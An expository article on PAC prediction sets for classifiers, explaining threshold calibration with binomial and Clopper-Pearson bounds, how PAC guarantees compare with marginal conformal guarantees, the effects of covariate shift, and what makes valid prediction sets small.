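# PAC Prediction Sets for Classifiers Under Distribution Shift

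## What is a prediction set, and what does a PAC guarantee promise?

A prediction set is a set of labels that a classifier returns for an input in place of a single label. For a photograph that an ordinary image classifier labels "husky", a set predictor might return "husky, wolf or malamute", which is correct if the true label is any of the three. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") prediction set comes with a proof that such sets rarely omit the true label. The proof uses a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that were not used to train the classifier.

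*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) points out that deep networks typically overfit their training data, so the probabilities they attach to their own answers are too high even on new data of the same kind. A prediction set with a proven error rate is a more reliable basis for decisions. The paper gives two examples. A doctor can read a small set as a confident diagnosis and a large one as a list of conditions that are still possible, and a self-driving car can avoid every path in the set predicted for a pedestrian.

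### From scores to nested sets

Most classifiers compute a number for every label before they answer. Call this number the score, f(x, y), with higher values for labels y that look more plausible for the input x. Often it is an estimated probability, though it need not be. Now fix a threshold τ and keep every label whose score reaches it:

C_τ(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ τ }

Suppose the classifier scores one photograph 0.55 for husky, 0.25 for wolf, 0.15 for malamute and 0.05 for coyote. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction set contains only husky. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 adds wolf, lowering it to 0.1 adds malamute, and lowering it to 0 includes every label. With a threshold of 0.6 the set is empty, which counts as an error whatever the animal is.

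Lowering the threshold τ can add labels to a prediction set but never removes any. In symbols, if τ₁ ≤ τ₂, then C_τ₂(x) ⊆ C_τ₁(x) for every input x. Because the sets are nested, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* that as τ rises, the sets can only shrink and the error can only grow.

The set C_τ misses the true label exactly when that label's score falls below τ, so its error is the probability that f(x, y) < τ for a new example (x, y). The scores of the wrong labels affect the size of the set but not whether it contains the true label. Choosing a set predictor from this family therefore means placing one cut-off in the distribution of true-label scores, however many parameters the classifier has.

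Prediction sets vary in size even though τ is the same for all inputs. A set is small when one label has nearly all the score, and larger when the classifier spreads its scores over many labels. In the 2020 paper, Park and colleagues show that the sets for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, became larger as the images became harder to classify.

### Two layers of probability

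Calibrating a set predictor and then using it involves two separate random draws. The first is the calibration set S of m independent examples from a distribution P. The second is the new example on which the predictor is right or wrong.

Hold the calibration set fixed for a moment. The method turns it into one threshold, and so into one set predictor C_S, which has a definite error:

error_P(C_S) = Pr [ y ∉ C_S(x) ], for a new example (x, y) from P

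The user cannot observe this number directly. Another calibration set would have led to another threshold and another error. The PAC guarantee limits how often the error comes out too large:

Pr over S [ error_P(C_S) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner condition, that the predictor misses at most a share ε of true labels, is the "approximately correct" part. The outer probability, taken over calibration sets, is the "probably" part. The user picks ε and δ. If a hundred teams each collected their own calibration set and ran the same method with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, then in expectation at least 95 of them would get a predictor whose error is 10% or less. The guarantee doesn't limit the error of the remaining predictors, and a team can't tell from the guarantee alone whether its own predictor is one of them.

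The guarantee holds for any P and any classifier scores, provided the calibration examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same P. It applies to the error averaged over inputs. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a predictor with an error of 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both groups can be unhappy with calling 5% the probability of error. Guarantees for each group or each class are possible, but they require larger prediction sets.

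A predictor that always returns every label satisfies the PAC guarantee. Its error is zero for every calibration set, so the condition holds for any ε and δ, but the user learns nothing from its sets. Requiring the error to equal ε does not rule out uninformative predictors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes one that ignores the data and returns all labels with probability 1 − ε and the empty set otherwise. Its error is exactly ε, and with 1,000 labels and ε = 0.1 its sets contain 900 labels on average.

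Validity alone is of little use. Vovk names two aims, validity and efficiency, where efficiency means that the sets should be as small as possible. For threshold sets, the largest τ that still satisfies the guarantee gives the smallest valid sets. A poor classifier's sets can be just as valid as a good one's, but they will be larger.

### The marginal guarantee, and how it differs

Most users meet prediction sets through conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vovk and others introduced in 1999. Its usual promise is the marginal guarantee, which has one layer of probability where the PAC guarantee has two:

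Pr over S and (x, y) together [ y ∉ C_S(x) ] ≤ ε

The error is at most ε on average over calibration sets. If ε is 10%, for example, a calibration set that leads to an error of 8% can offset one that leads to 12%.

For split conformal prediction, the variant that sets calibration data aside, we can calculate exactly how much the error depends on the luck of the calibration draw. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the method sorts the true-label scores of the calibration examples and sets τ at the 100th lowest, so 901 of the 1,000 examples have scores at or above the threshold. (The count is 901 rather than 900 to correct for the finite sample.) Each calibration score can then be replaced by the share of the population that scores at least as high. If the scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur, these shares behave like 1,000 independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for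 any classifier and any data. The predictor's coverage, meaning one minus its error, is the 901st smallest share, which follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove. When ties do occur, coverage tends to be higher than this distribution gives, never lower.

The mean of Beta(901, 100) is 0.90, as the marginal guarantee requires. Its standard deviation is about 0.0095. Since the distribution is nearly symmetric around its mean, roughly half of all calibration sets produce a predictor with slightly less than 90% coverage. The same formula gives the values for smaller and larger calibration sets, again with ε = 0.1:

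| Calibration examples | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Calibration sets with coverage below 90% | Coverage exceeded by 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 0.030 | 45% | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.0095 | 48% | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | Beta(9001, 1000) | 0.0030 | 49.5% | 89.5% |

More calibration data makes a shortfall smaller, because the spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, but it does not make a shortfall rarer.

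In PAC terms, the middle row means that split conformal prediction run at 10% with 1,000 examples guarantees ε = 0.1 only with a failure probability δ of about 0.48. With δ = 0.05, the smallest ε it can guarantee is about 0.116. A user who wants 10% error with 95% confidence has to choose a somewhat lower threshold, using a rule that allows fewer misses on the calibration set, and accept somewhat larger prediction sets.

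Neither the PAC guarantee nor the marginal guarantee implies the other at the same ε. A PAC guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 allows total failure on 5% of calibration sets, so it only limits the average error to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05, or 14.5%. A method that always includes the true label for 90% of calibration sets and never includes it for the other 10% satisfies the marginal guarantee at ε = 0.1, but it fails this PAC guarantee because its error exceeds ε on more than 5% of calibration sets.

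Angelopoulos and colleagues show that something close to this can happen in full conformal prediction, a variant that sets no data aside and recomputes the scores for every candidate label. When inputs are continuous, there is a score function for which coverage drops to zero on a share of data sets close to ε, even though the marginal guarantee still holds. That score function is highly degenerate, and they note that the scores people use in practice will often behave well. The Beta distribution rules out this failure for split conformal prediction.

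### Which promise suits a user who calibrates once?

The answer depends mostly on how many predictions are made from each data set. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) describes an experiment for each guarantee. For the marginal guarantee, we collect a data set, make a single prediction, check it, and start again with fresh data. Over many repetitions, the share of misses stays below about ε. For the PAC guarantee, we collect a data set, build the predictor, apply it to many new inputs, and record the share of misses. Over many repetitions, that share is at most ε in at least 1 − δ of the runs.

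A hospital that calibrates a diagnostic tool in January and uses it on every patient until December is running the second experiment once. All its patients share the same threshold, so the effect of an unlucky calibration set does not average out over the year. The hospital should therefore want the PAC guarantee. Qiu and colleagues also lean toward this guarantee for the many applications in which one model serves many new cases.

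The marginal guarantee suits someone who calibrates once to make one prediction. For that person, ε bounds the chance of a miss over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new example, without a second parameter or any extra widening of the sets. The guarantee may also suit the maker of the diagnostic tool, who calibrates it separately at two hundred hospitals of similar size and cares about the total number of misses, though each hospital would still have reason to want a stronger guarantee.

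The two promises also rest on different assumptions. The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeable data, meaning every ordering of the examples is equally likely. The positive results for PAC coverage need independent draws from one distribution because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, the error settles near its intended value only if the calibration scores reflect the true distribution of scores, and exchangeability alone does not ensure that.

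### From tolerance limits to PAC learning

Statisticians knew the distinction long before anyone applied it to classifiers. In 1941 Samuel Wilks studied how large a sample must be to set tolerance limits, bounds within which a stated proportion of a population should lie. Proschan's *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a 1952 report of the US National Bureau of Standards, distinguished intervals that contain a proportion of the population "on the average" from intervals that contain at least that proportion in a stated share of repeated samples.

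Proschan gives the example of an engineer who measures the voltages of 30 batteries from a production line and finds a mean of 7.52 and a standard deviation of 0.90. Limits of 5.65 and 9.39 volts will contain, on average, 95% of all the batteries, which is the marginal guarantee. The engineer may instead want limits that include at least 80% of the batteries with 95% confidence, which is the PAC guarantee with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. Proschan also showed that limits of the first kind coincide with a confidence interval for one future observation, so the marginal guarantee can be read as a statement about a single prediction.

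The name PAC came from computer science. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of learning in which a successful learner must, with high probability over its training examples, find a rule with low error. In 2012 Vovk connected this kind of guarantee to conformal prediction and the classical theory of tolerance regions, under the name "training-conditional validity". He proved that split conformal predictors (he calls them inductive) satisfy a two-parameter guarantee of Valiant's type at a slightly larger error level, without any change to the method. He also showed how to deduce this result from the theory of tolerance regions. The 2020 paper by Park and colleagues used learning theory to apply the idea to deep networks, and its central bound can be shown, with some work, to be equivalent to Vovk's.

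### When the new data come from somewhere else

Everything so far has assumed that calibration data and new data have the same distribution, but in practice they often don't. The labelled data come from the source distribution, P, while the classifier has to work on data from the target distribution, Q. For a plant-identification app, the source might be botanists' careful photographs and the target might be walkers' blurry snapshots.

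Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so p(y | x) = q(y | x). Park and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car trained on images from both day and night but then used at night. Dark images become more common, but the probability that a given dark image shows a pedestrian does not change.

Even a change this mild can break the guarantee. Suppose that 80% of the calibration images show daytime and 20% show night, and that a set predictor misses the true label on 5% of day images and 30% of night images. Its error on the source is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 10%. If the car then drives 20% of the time by day and 80% at night, the error rises to 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30, or 25%, even though the classifier is no worse on any given image.

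The importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is how many times as likely an input is under the target as under the source. In this example, a night image has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a day image has weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The maximum weight b, an upper bound on all the weights, is 4 here. If the calibration set contained no night images, a night image would have no finite weight, and the calibration data would provide no evidence about the error at night.

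Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so p(x | y) = q(x | y). For example, a clinic sees more patients with flu during flu season, but a flu patient has the same symptoms in January as in July.

Unrestricted shift covers everything else, including changes in the relation between input and label. When a recession begins, a bank may see different loan applicants, and an applicant with a given income and credit history may also be more likely to default than a year earlier. Importance weights on the inputs cannot represent this change in default risk.

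It is often hard to establish empirically whether a real shift is a covariate shift. Qiu and colleagues study HIV risk in a South African cohort, with urban and rural communities as the source and peri-urban communities as the target. The two populations differ severely in their mix of communities by HIV prevalence. To check whether the distribution of outcomes given the inputs had also changed, they trained a predictor on each population and found that the predictions were similar. This supports the covariate shift assumption but doesn't prove it. The comparison also required labels from the target, and a user with plenty of those could calibrate on them directly.

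The usual situation is harder: labelled examples from P, unlabelled inputs from Q, and a wish for the same promise as before, now about the target:

Pr over S from P [ error_Q(C_S) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is still over calibration sets drawn from the source distribution, but the inner error is now defined over the target distribution, where the user has no labels to measure it.

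## How is the threshold chosen when calibration and deployment data match?

When the source and target distributions are the same (P = Q), the goal is to find the highest threshold τ that satisfies the PAC guarantee. In 2020, Park and colleagues gave a rule for this that relies mainly on the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

### Counting misses

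When we choose a threshold τ before looking at the calibration data, the set predictor C_τ misses the true label of each calibration example independently, with probability equal to its true error. The number of misses among m examples therefore follows a binomial distribution. With m = 1,000 and a true error of 10%, the predictor misses 100 examples on average, and the count is within 19 of that in about 95% of calibration sets.

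The probability of at most k misses at an error rate of ε is

F(k; m, ε) = Σ (m choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(m − i), summed over i from 0 to k

For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this sum is about 0.0485 at k = 84 and about 0.061 at k = 85. So a predictor with a 10% error rate has 84 or fewer misses on just under 5% of calibration sets. A predictor with a higher error rate does so even less often, because F falls as the error rate rises. If we fix τ in advance and then count 84 misses, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%.

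Park and colleagues use this test to choose τ. Let k be the largest whole number for which F(k; m, ε) ≤ δ. They set τ to the highest value at which the predictor misses at most k calibration examples.

### Sort, count and read off

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute f(x, y) for each calibration example, where y is its true label.
2. Sort these m scores from lowest to highest.
3. Add up the terms of F(k; m, ε) for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and keep the last k at which the sum is still no larger than δ.
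4. Set τ to the (k + 1)th lowest score.

At this τ, the k examples with lower scores are misses. The next example's score equals τ, so its true label is still included, but any higher τ would exclude it too. For instance, with 50 examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k is 1. If the lowest true-label scores are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.11, then τ = 0.07, and the predictor returns every label that scores at least 0.07 for each new input.

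Step 3 uses only m, ε and δ, so a user can calculate k before collecting any labels. If the sum exceeds δ even at k = 0, no threshold chosen from the data qualifies. In that case, Park and colleagues (2021) set τ = 0, which returns every label when scores cannot be negative.

### Why choosing the threshold from the data does no harm

The argument so far has a gap because the binomial distribution applies to a threshold fixed before seeing the data, but we choose the threshold using the same scores on which we count misses. A threshold chosen because it has few misses might have few by luck.

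The usual remedy is a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the candidates. With a grid of 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.05, each candidate's failure probability could be at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that would reduce the number of misses allowed from 84 to 64, so the prediction sets would have to be larger.

Thresholds don't need this correction, because their sets are nested. Write τ̂ for the threshold that the rule picks, and τ* for the highest threshold whose true error is at most ε. Nobody can compute τ* without knowing P, but it is a fixed number that does not depend on the calibration set. Assume for now that the true-label scores have a continuous distribution, so that the error at τ* is exactly ε. The proof by Park and colleagues then goes as follows:

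- Suppose the rule fails, meaning that the error at τ̂ is greater than ε. Since error can only grow with the threshold, τ̂ must lie above τ*.
- Lowering the threshold from τ̂ to τ* can only remove misses. The rule ensured at most k misses at τ̂, so there are at most k at τ* too.
- But τ* is fixed, so the number of calibration misses there is binomial with error rate ε. The probability that it is at most k is F(k; m, ε), which is at most δ by the choice of k.

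The rule fails with probability at most δ. All the bad thresholds lie above τ*, and the rule can pick one only if the same unlikely event occurs at τ*. We therefore only need to bound the probability of that event, however many thresholds the rule searches.

Vovk remarks that the resulting guarantee is very similar to the standard one for a hold-out test, which counts a finished classifier's errors on fresh data. So for this one-parameter family, choosing the predictor and certifying it on the same data reduces confidence no more than certifying a predictor that was already finished.

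The continuity assumption fails when scores come in coarse steps. For example, a classifier that scores each label by its share among ten neighbouring examples can only produce scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so many calibration examples will tie. Vovk's proof covers this case with a small change. If τ̂ is above τ*, the predictor misses every calibration example that scores τ* or lower. The probability of such a score is at least ε, even when many examples score exactly τ*, so the chance of seeing at most k of them is still no more than F(k; m, ε). The guarantee therefore holds with ties, although they can make the sets larger than necessary.

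### The Clopper-Pearson bound and the link to conformal prediction

In 1934 Clopper and Pearson published an exact confidence bound for an unknown probability. Given k misses in m independent trials, their upper bound is the smallest error rate that would make so few misses suspicious:

θ̄(k; m, δ) = the smallest θ for which F(k; m, θ) ≤ δ (or 1 if there is none)

The true error lies below θ̄ with probability at least 1 − δ. In 2021 Park and colleagues restated their rule as choosing the highest τ whose Clopper-Pearson bound is at most ε. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, 84 misses give a bound of about 9.99% and 85 give about 10.1%, so both versions of the rule allow at most 84 misses when ε = 0.1. The restated version is easier to correct for covariate shift because one can change the sample used to compute the bound without changing the bound's formula.

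The equivalence with the result of Vovk is now easy to see. In the notation used here, his condition for a split conformal predictor run at a nominal level ε′ to satisfy the PAC guarantee is

F(⌊ε′(m + 1) − 1⌋; m, ε) ≤ δ

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The rounded number is the count of calibration misses that the conformal method accepts, so this is the condition on k again. To get the same threshold from conformal software, a user can set ε′ = (k + 1)/(m + 1). For 1,000 examples that is 85/1,001, or about 8.5%. The PAC predictor is simply a split conformal predictor that aims for an average error of 8.5% so that it will stay below 10% on 95% of calibration sets.

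The marginal rule at the full 10% level allows 99 misses instead of 84, so its failure probability is about 48% rather than 5%.

For continuous scores, Vovk's condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so a better proof could not raise the count by even one. At k = 85, the error would exceed 10% on about 6.1% of calibration sets, whatever the data and the classifier. Reducing set size further requires better scores, which the next section covers.

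*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) presents a recent version of the rule, called "Small-Sample Beta Correction", which picks the position in the sorted list from the beta distribution of coverage. The paper also gives a variant for a finite window of future cases. The ordinary PAC guarantee covers only the true error, and the share of misses in a window varies around that by chance. A clinic whose predictor has a true error of 9.5% may well see more than 10% misses among its next 200 patients. The variant applies the guarantee to the share of misses in the window itself.

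### How many calibration examples does the rule need?

The least demanding case is k = 0, where the predictor may miss no calibration example at all. The sum then has a single term, and the condition is

(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this condition first holds at m = 29. With 28 examples, a predictor with a 10% error rate has a 5.2% chance of making no errors, which is slightly above δ. Lowering δ to 0.00001 raises the minimum to 110 examples. With ε = 0.01, the minimum is 299 examples at δ = 0.05 and 1,146 at δ = 0.00001. The minimum grows roughly as ln(1/δ)/ε, so dividing ε by ten requires about ten times as many labels, while dividing δ by five thousand requires fewer than four times as many.

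A user at the minimum gets a valid predictor but probably not a good one. The threshold equals the lowest true-label score in the whole calibration set, so one blurred or mislabelled photograph can push τ close to zero and fill every later set with implausible labels. More data lets the rule ignore a few such examples. These are the exact allowances for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| Calibration examples | Misses allowed by the PAC rule | As a share | Misses allowed by the marginal rule |
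|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 4 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 9 |
| 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 19 |
| 500 | 38 | 7.6% | 49 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% | 99 |

The share approaches 10% slowly, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. The same calculation can be used to find how much data a desired confidence requires. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which studies the states a dynamical system can reach, computes the required number of calibration examples from the inverse of the beta distribution.

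Simpler formulas exist, but they waste data. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, use Hoeffding's inequality as a warm-up example. It limits the share of calibration misses to

ε − √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

For m = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding formula allows 61 misses, while the exact rule allows 84. The exact rule would allow the same 61 misses at δ = 0.00001, so the Hoeffding formula is as strict as an exact rule with 99.999% confidence but guarantees only 95%. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound whenever the loss is binary (hit or miss).

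A cruder bound comes from the general theory of learning. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of classifiers is, and for a single threshold it equals 1. The VC bound holds for all thresholds at once, and Park and colleagues considered it as a naive way to set the limit:

ε − √( (ln(2m) + 1 + ln(4/δ)) / m )

With the same 1,000 examples, the square root is 0.114. This makes the permitted share of misses negative, so the VC bound certifies no threshold. The bound needs more than 1,300 examples to permit zero misses, while the binomial rule needs 29. The difference widens as ε shrinks, because the required number of examples grows as 1/ε² for the VC bound, up to logarithmic factors, and as 1/ε for the binomial rule.

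As a rule of thumb, Bates and colleagues suggest about 1,000 calibration points for an error level of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. They base this on simulations that include losses that vary much less than a hit-or-miss loss. For prediction sets, 10,000 points for an error level of 0.001 looks optimistic. With δ = 0.1, the binomial rule then allows 5 misses, or 0.05% of the points, which is only half the error rate the user was willing to accept.

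### The 2020 experiments

Park and colleagues tested the rule on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, using a ResNet network. They used 20,000 images for calibration and set the maximum error at 1% and the failure probability at 0.00001. With these settings, the formula above allows 142 misses, or 0.71% of the calibration images. The VC bound subtracts 3.5 percentage points from the 1%, so it failed here too, and the paper reports no valid sets from it.

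When the experiment was repeated with two older networks, the sets missed the true label on 0.66% of separate test images for AlexNet and 0.61% for GoogLeNet, both well below 1%. The single best guess was wrong 47.83% of the time for AlexNet, 29.41% for GoogLeNet and 21.34% for ResNet, and the prediction sets shrank in the same order. ResNet's sets were also much larger for images it mislabelled than for those it labelled correctly. All three networks are now old, but the rule does not depend on which network is used.

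The paper also tested the obvious alternative of trusting the network's probabilities and adding labels, most probable first, until the total reaches 99%. This method did not reliably meet the error level. On ImageNet it came close after temperature scaling, which rescales the probabilities, but its sets were then much larger than those from the binomial rule.

A smaller experiment, on hospital alarms, better shows what the guarantee means. Hospital monitors sound so many false alarms that staff stop responding. Park and colleagues calibrated a two-label predictor ("true alarm" and "false alarm") on 1,000 alarms from a children's hospital, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.00001, and proposed silencing an alarm whenever the prediction set contained only "false alarm". On the test data, this rule silenced 176 of 630 false alarms and 13 of 187 true ones. The overall error was 13 out of 817, or 1.59%,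 within the 2% limit.

The PAC guarantee limits misses as a share of all alarms, including the many for which the predictor returned both labels and could not be wrong. It puts no 2% limit on the error rate among silenced alarms, which is what a nurse wants to know. The paper is therefore wrong to conclude that a silenced alarm is false with probability at least 1 − ε, or 98%. In its own data, 13 of the 189 silenced alarms were true, an error rate of 6.9%.

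The 1.59% test error is surprisingly high. With 1,000 examples and these settings, the rule allows only 3 calibration misses, so we would expect a test error of about 0.4%. If the alarms were independent draws from one distribution, 13 or more misses among 817 would occur about once in 300 attempts. But the alarms came from only 100 patients, and alarms from the same child probably resemble each other, which may explain the discrepancy. Clustered like this, 1,000 examples carry less information than the 1,000 independent examples the binomial formula requires.

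The method can also miss its target without any such complication. In one of two small regression tasks in the same paper, the measured error was 12.5%, above the limit of 10%. The paper suggests that δ = 0.05 was too generous. A small test set could also produce this result by chance, since the measured error is only an estimate.

### Other kinds of loss

Counting misses treats all errors alike. Bates and colleagues extend the idea to risk-controlling prediction sets, where the user assigns a loss to each outcome and the method keeps the average loss below a chosen level with probability at least 1 − δ. In their brain-scan example, the loss is 100 if the set omits a true diagnosis of "stroke" and 0.1 if it omits a true diagnosis of "normal". For a photograph of several objects, the loss can be the share of them that the set omits. The procedure needs a loss that never rises when the set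 grows, and an upper confidence bound on the average loss at each threshold. It then takes the smallest sets for which this bound, and the bound at every lower threshold, is below the chosen level. The proof is the one given above, with average loss in place of error and a different bound. For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound that adapts to the variance of the losses. For losses with no upper limit, they show that no useful finite-sample bound exists without further assumptions.

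Some losses, such as the share of wrong labels in a set, can go up or down as the set grows, so there is no single τ* with all the bad thresholds on one side. *Learn then Test* (2021) handles these losses by testing, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that its risk is too high. It computes a p-value for each setting from the calibration data and corrects for multiple testing, so that with probability at least 1 − δ every setting it accepts keeps the risk below the limit. The user can then pick whichever accepted setting gives the most useful sets. This works for any loss with a valid p-value and for settings with several parameters, but the correction makes the test stricter. With the simplest correction and 1,000 candidates, an ordinary hit-or-miss loss would be allowed only 64 misses, as under the union bound.

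## What makes a valid set small?

Calibration makes the sets valid for any score that the user fixes beforehand, but their size depends on the score. Suppose someone ignores the classifier and gives every label a random score between 0 and 1. With 1,000 calibration examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee still holds, but the sets contain about 91.5% of all labels on average. With a good classifier's scores, the same rule might return one or two labels per input.

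### The smallest possible sets

Suppose we know the true probability p(y | x) of every label y for every input x. We want to find the smallest average set size among all set predictors with error at most ε, including those that don't use a threshold.

A set predictor amounts to a list of pairs (x, y), where a pair is on the list if the set for x contains y. Adding a pair to the list has two effects:

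- Average set size rises by p(x), the probability of the input x.
- Coverage rises by p(x) · p(y | x), the probability that x occurs with y as its true label.

The coverage gained per unit of size is therefore p(y | x). To reach the required coverage with as few labels as possible, we add pairs in order of p(y | x), highest first, and stop when coverage reaches 1 − ε. This gives

C*(x) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ t }

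with one threshold t for all inputs.

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, derive this result from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem of 1933 about the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. The argument is short. Let C be any other set predictor with coverage of at least 1 − ε. Pairs that belong only to C have p(y | x) below t, so they add more than 1/t units of size for each unit of coverage. Pairs that belong only to C* add at most 1/t. Therefore

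average size of C − average size of C* ≥ (1/t) × (coverage of C − coverage of C*)

If C* has coverage of exactly 1 − ε, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so C cannot be smaller than C* on average. When many pairs tie at t, including all of them may raise coverage above 1 − ε. The best predictor then includes only some of the tied pairs, at random if necessary.

This result assumes a known distribution and does not cover calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves a version for any sample size. Conformal prediction with p(y | x) as its score and random tie-breaking has the smallest average set size of all methods that satisfy the marginal guarantee for every exchangeable distribution. The proof treats a set predictor as a test that rejects labels. Rejecting the true label is a type I error. Failing to reject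 a label picked uniformly at random is a type II error, and average set size is proportional to the rate of these errors. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows how to minimise that rate.

The score p(y | x) is also best for the PAC rule. If scores are continuous, the true error after calibration has the same distribution whichever score the user fixed, because the rule uses only the rank order of the calibration scores. At each value of that error, a threshold on p(y | x) gives the smallest sets, and therefore the smallest expected size.

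### What average coverage leaves out

Suppose there are three labels and two equally common kinds of input. For easy inputs, the label probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. For hard inputs, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding labels in order of probability gives:

| Label added | Average set size | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs, 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Hard inputs, 0.5 | 1.0 | 70% |
| Hard inputs, 0.3 | 1.5 | 85% |
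| Hard inputs, 0.2 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Easy inputs, 0.1 | 2.5 | 100% |

For 85% average coverage, the best sets hold one label for easy inputs and two for hard ones, or 1.5 on average. But coverage is 90% for the easy inputs and only 80% for the hard ones.

Now suppose the user wants at least 85% coverage in each group. The top two labels for a hard input reach only 80%, so the set must include all three, and the average size rises from 1.5 to 2. Part of this increase comes from having to add whole labels. If the predictor instead adds the third label for a random quarter of the hard inputs, their coverage is exactly 85% and the average size is 1.625.

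In this example, lowering the common threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 is enough to reach 85% in both groups, but a common threshold doesn't always give the smallest sets. Suppose a third kind of input has one label at 0.5 and five at 0.1. It needs a threshold of 0.1 to reach 85%, but using that threshold everywhere would add an unnecessary second label to every easy input. Bach (2025) makes the general point in *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs*, using optimisation. If the penalty λ for a miss is the same on every input, a label is worth including when p(y | x) ≥ 1/λ. This is a common threshold and controls only average coverage. To control coverage on each input, λ has to vary with x.

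Tibshirani and colleagues describe the same effect in regression, where the most efficient prediction intervals are narrower in high-variance regions than intervals that scale with the standard deviation, which lowers coverage there. Rare classes can also have low coverage. In an example by Sadinle and colleagues, 95% of cases belong to one of two overlapping classes. Returning only the more probable label covers about 96% of all cases but only about 32% of the rare class. They show that when each class has its own error level, the smallest sets use a separate threshold for each class.

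When the required coverage is low, some of the smallest sets are empty. A user who stopped at 45% in the table would return an empty set for every hard input. One remedy from Sadinle and colleagues is to replace each empty set with the classifier's single best guess. This cannot reduce coverage, and it increases average size by the share of inputs whose sets were empty.

### The best ranking survives covariate shift

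On the target distribution, adding label y to the set for input x increases average size by q(x) and coverage by q(x) · q(y | x). The coverage gained per unit of size is therefore q(y | x), which equals the source probability p(y | x) under covariate shift. Labels should enter the sets in the same order as on the source distribution, and only the threshold changes.

Suppose 80% of the target inputs are hard. The old threshold of 0.3 now gives coverage of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 82%, which is below the required 85%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises coverage to 98%, with an average set size of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, or 2.6 labels.

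A user who knew p(y | x) would therefore have no reason to change the score for the target. A real classifier only estimates these probabilities, and its estimates are likely to be worst for inputs that were rare in training. If those inputs are common in the target, a better score could make the prediction sets smaller.

### Temperature scaling

Set size depends on how the score ranks labels, both within an input and across inputs. If we apply the same increasing function to all scores, for instance by squaring every probability, the calibrated threshold changes in the same way and the sets stay the same. Errors in the estimated probabilities therefore affect set size only if they change this ranking.

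Temperature scaling changes the second of these rankings. It raises each estimated probability to a power β and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1 for each input:

f_β(y | x) = f(y | x)^β / Σ f(y′ | x)^β, summed over all labels y′

A β below 1 makes overconfident probabilities less extreme. Scaling cannot change the order of labels within one input, because their probabilities all go through the same increasing function and are rescaled by the same factor. That factor differs between inputs, so scaling can change the order of labels from different inputs. Suppose a network gives one photograph the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, and another 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. With β = 0.5, these become about 0.62 and 0.38 for the first and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for the second. The second photograph's top label scores higher than the first's before scaling and lower afterwards.

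With only two possible labels, temperature scaling has no effect on calibrated sets. A label's new probability depends only on its old probability and increases with it, so scaling preserves the ranking of labels across inputs as well as within each input.

In 2020 Park and colleagues chose β by maximum likelihood, picking the value that made the observed labels most probable. This makes the estimated probabilities more accurate overall but doesn't directly minimise set size. They note that it isn't obvious in advance that temperature scaling improves the sets, so it is worth comparing set sizes with and without it.

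### Cumulative scores

Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced adaptive prediction sets (APS) in 2020 to make coverage more even across inputs. The method ranks the labels of an input x from most to least probable. In a simple version, the score of a label is one minus the total probability of the labels ranked above it. The set for x includes labels from the top of the ranking until their total probability exceeds 1 − τ. If the estimated probabilities were exactly right, every input would have coverage above 1 − τ. They are not exact, so the method calibrates τ on data.

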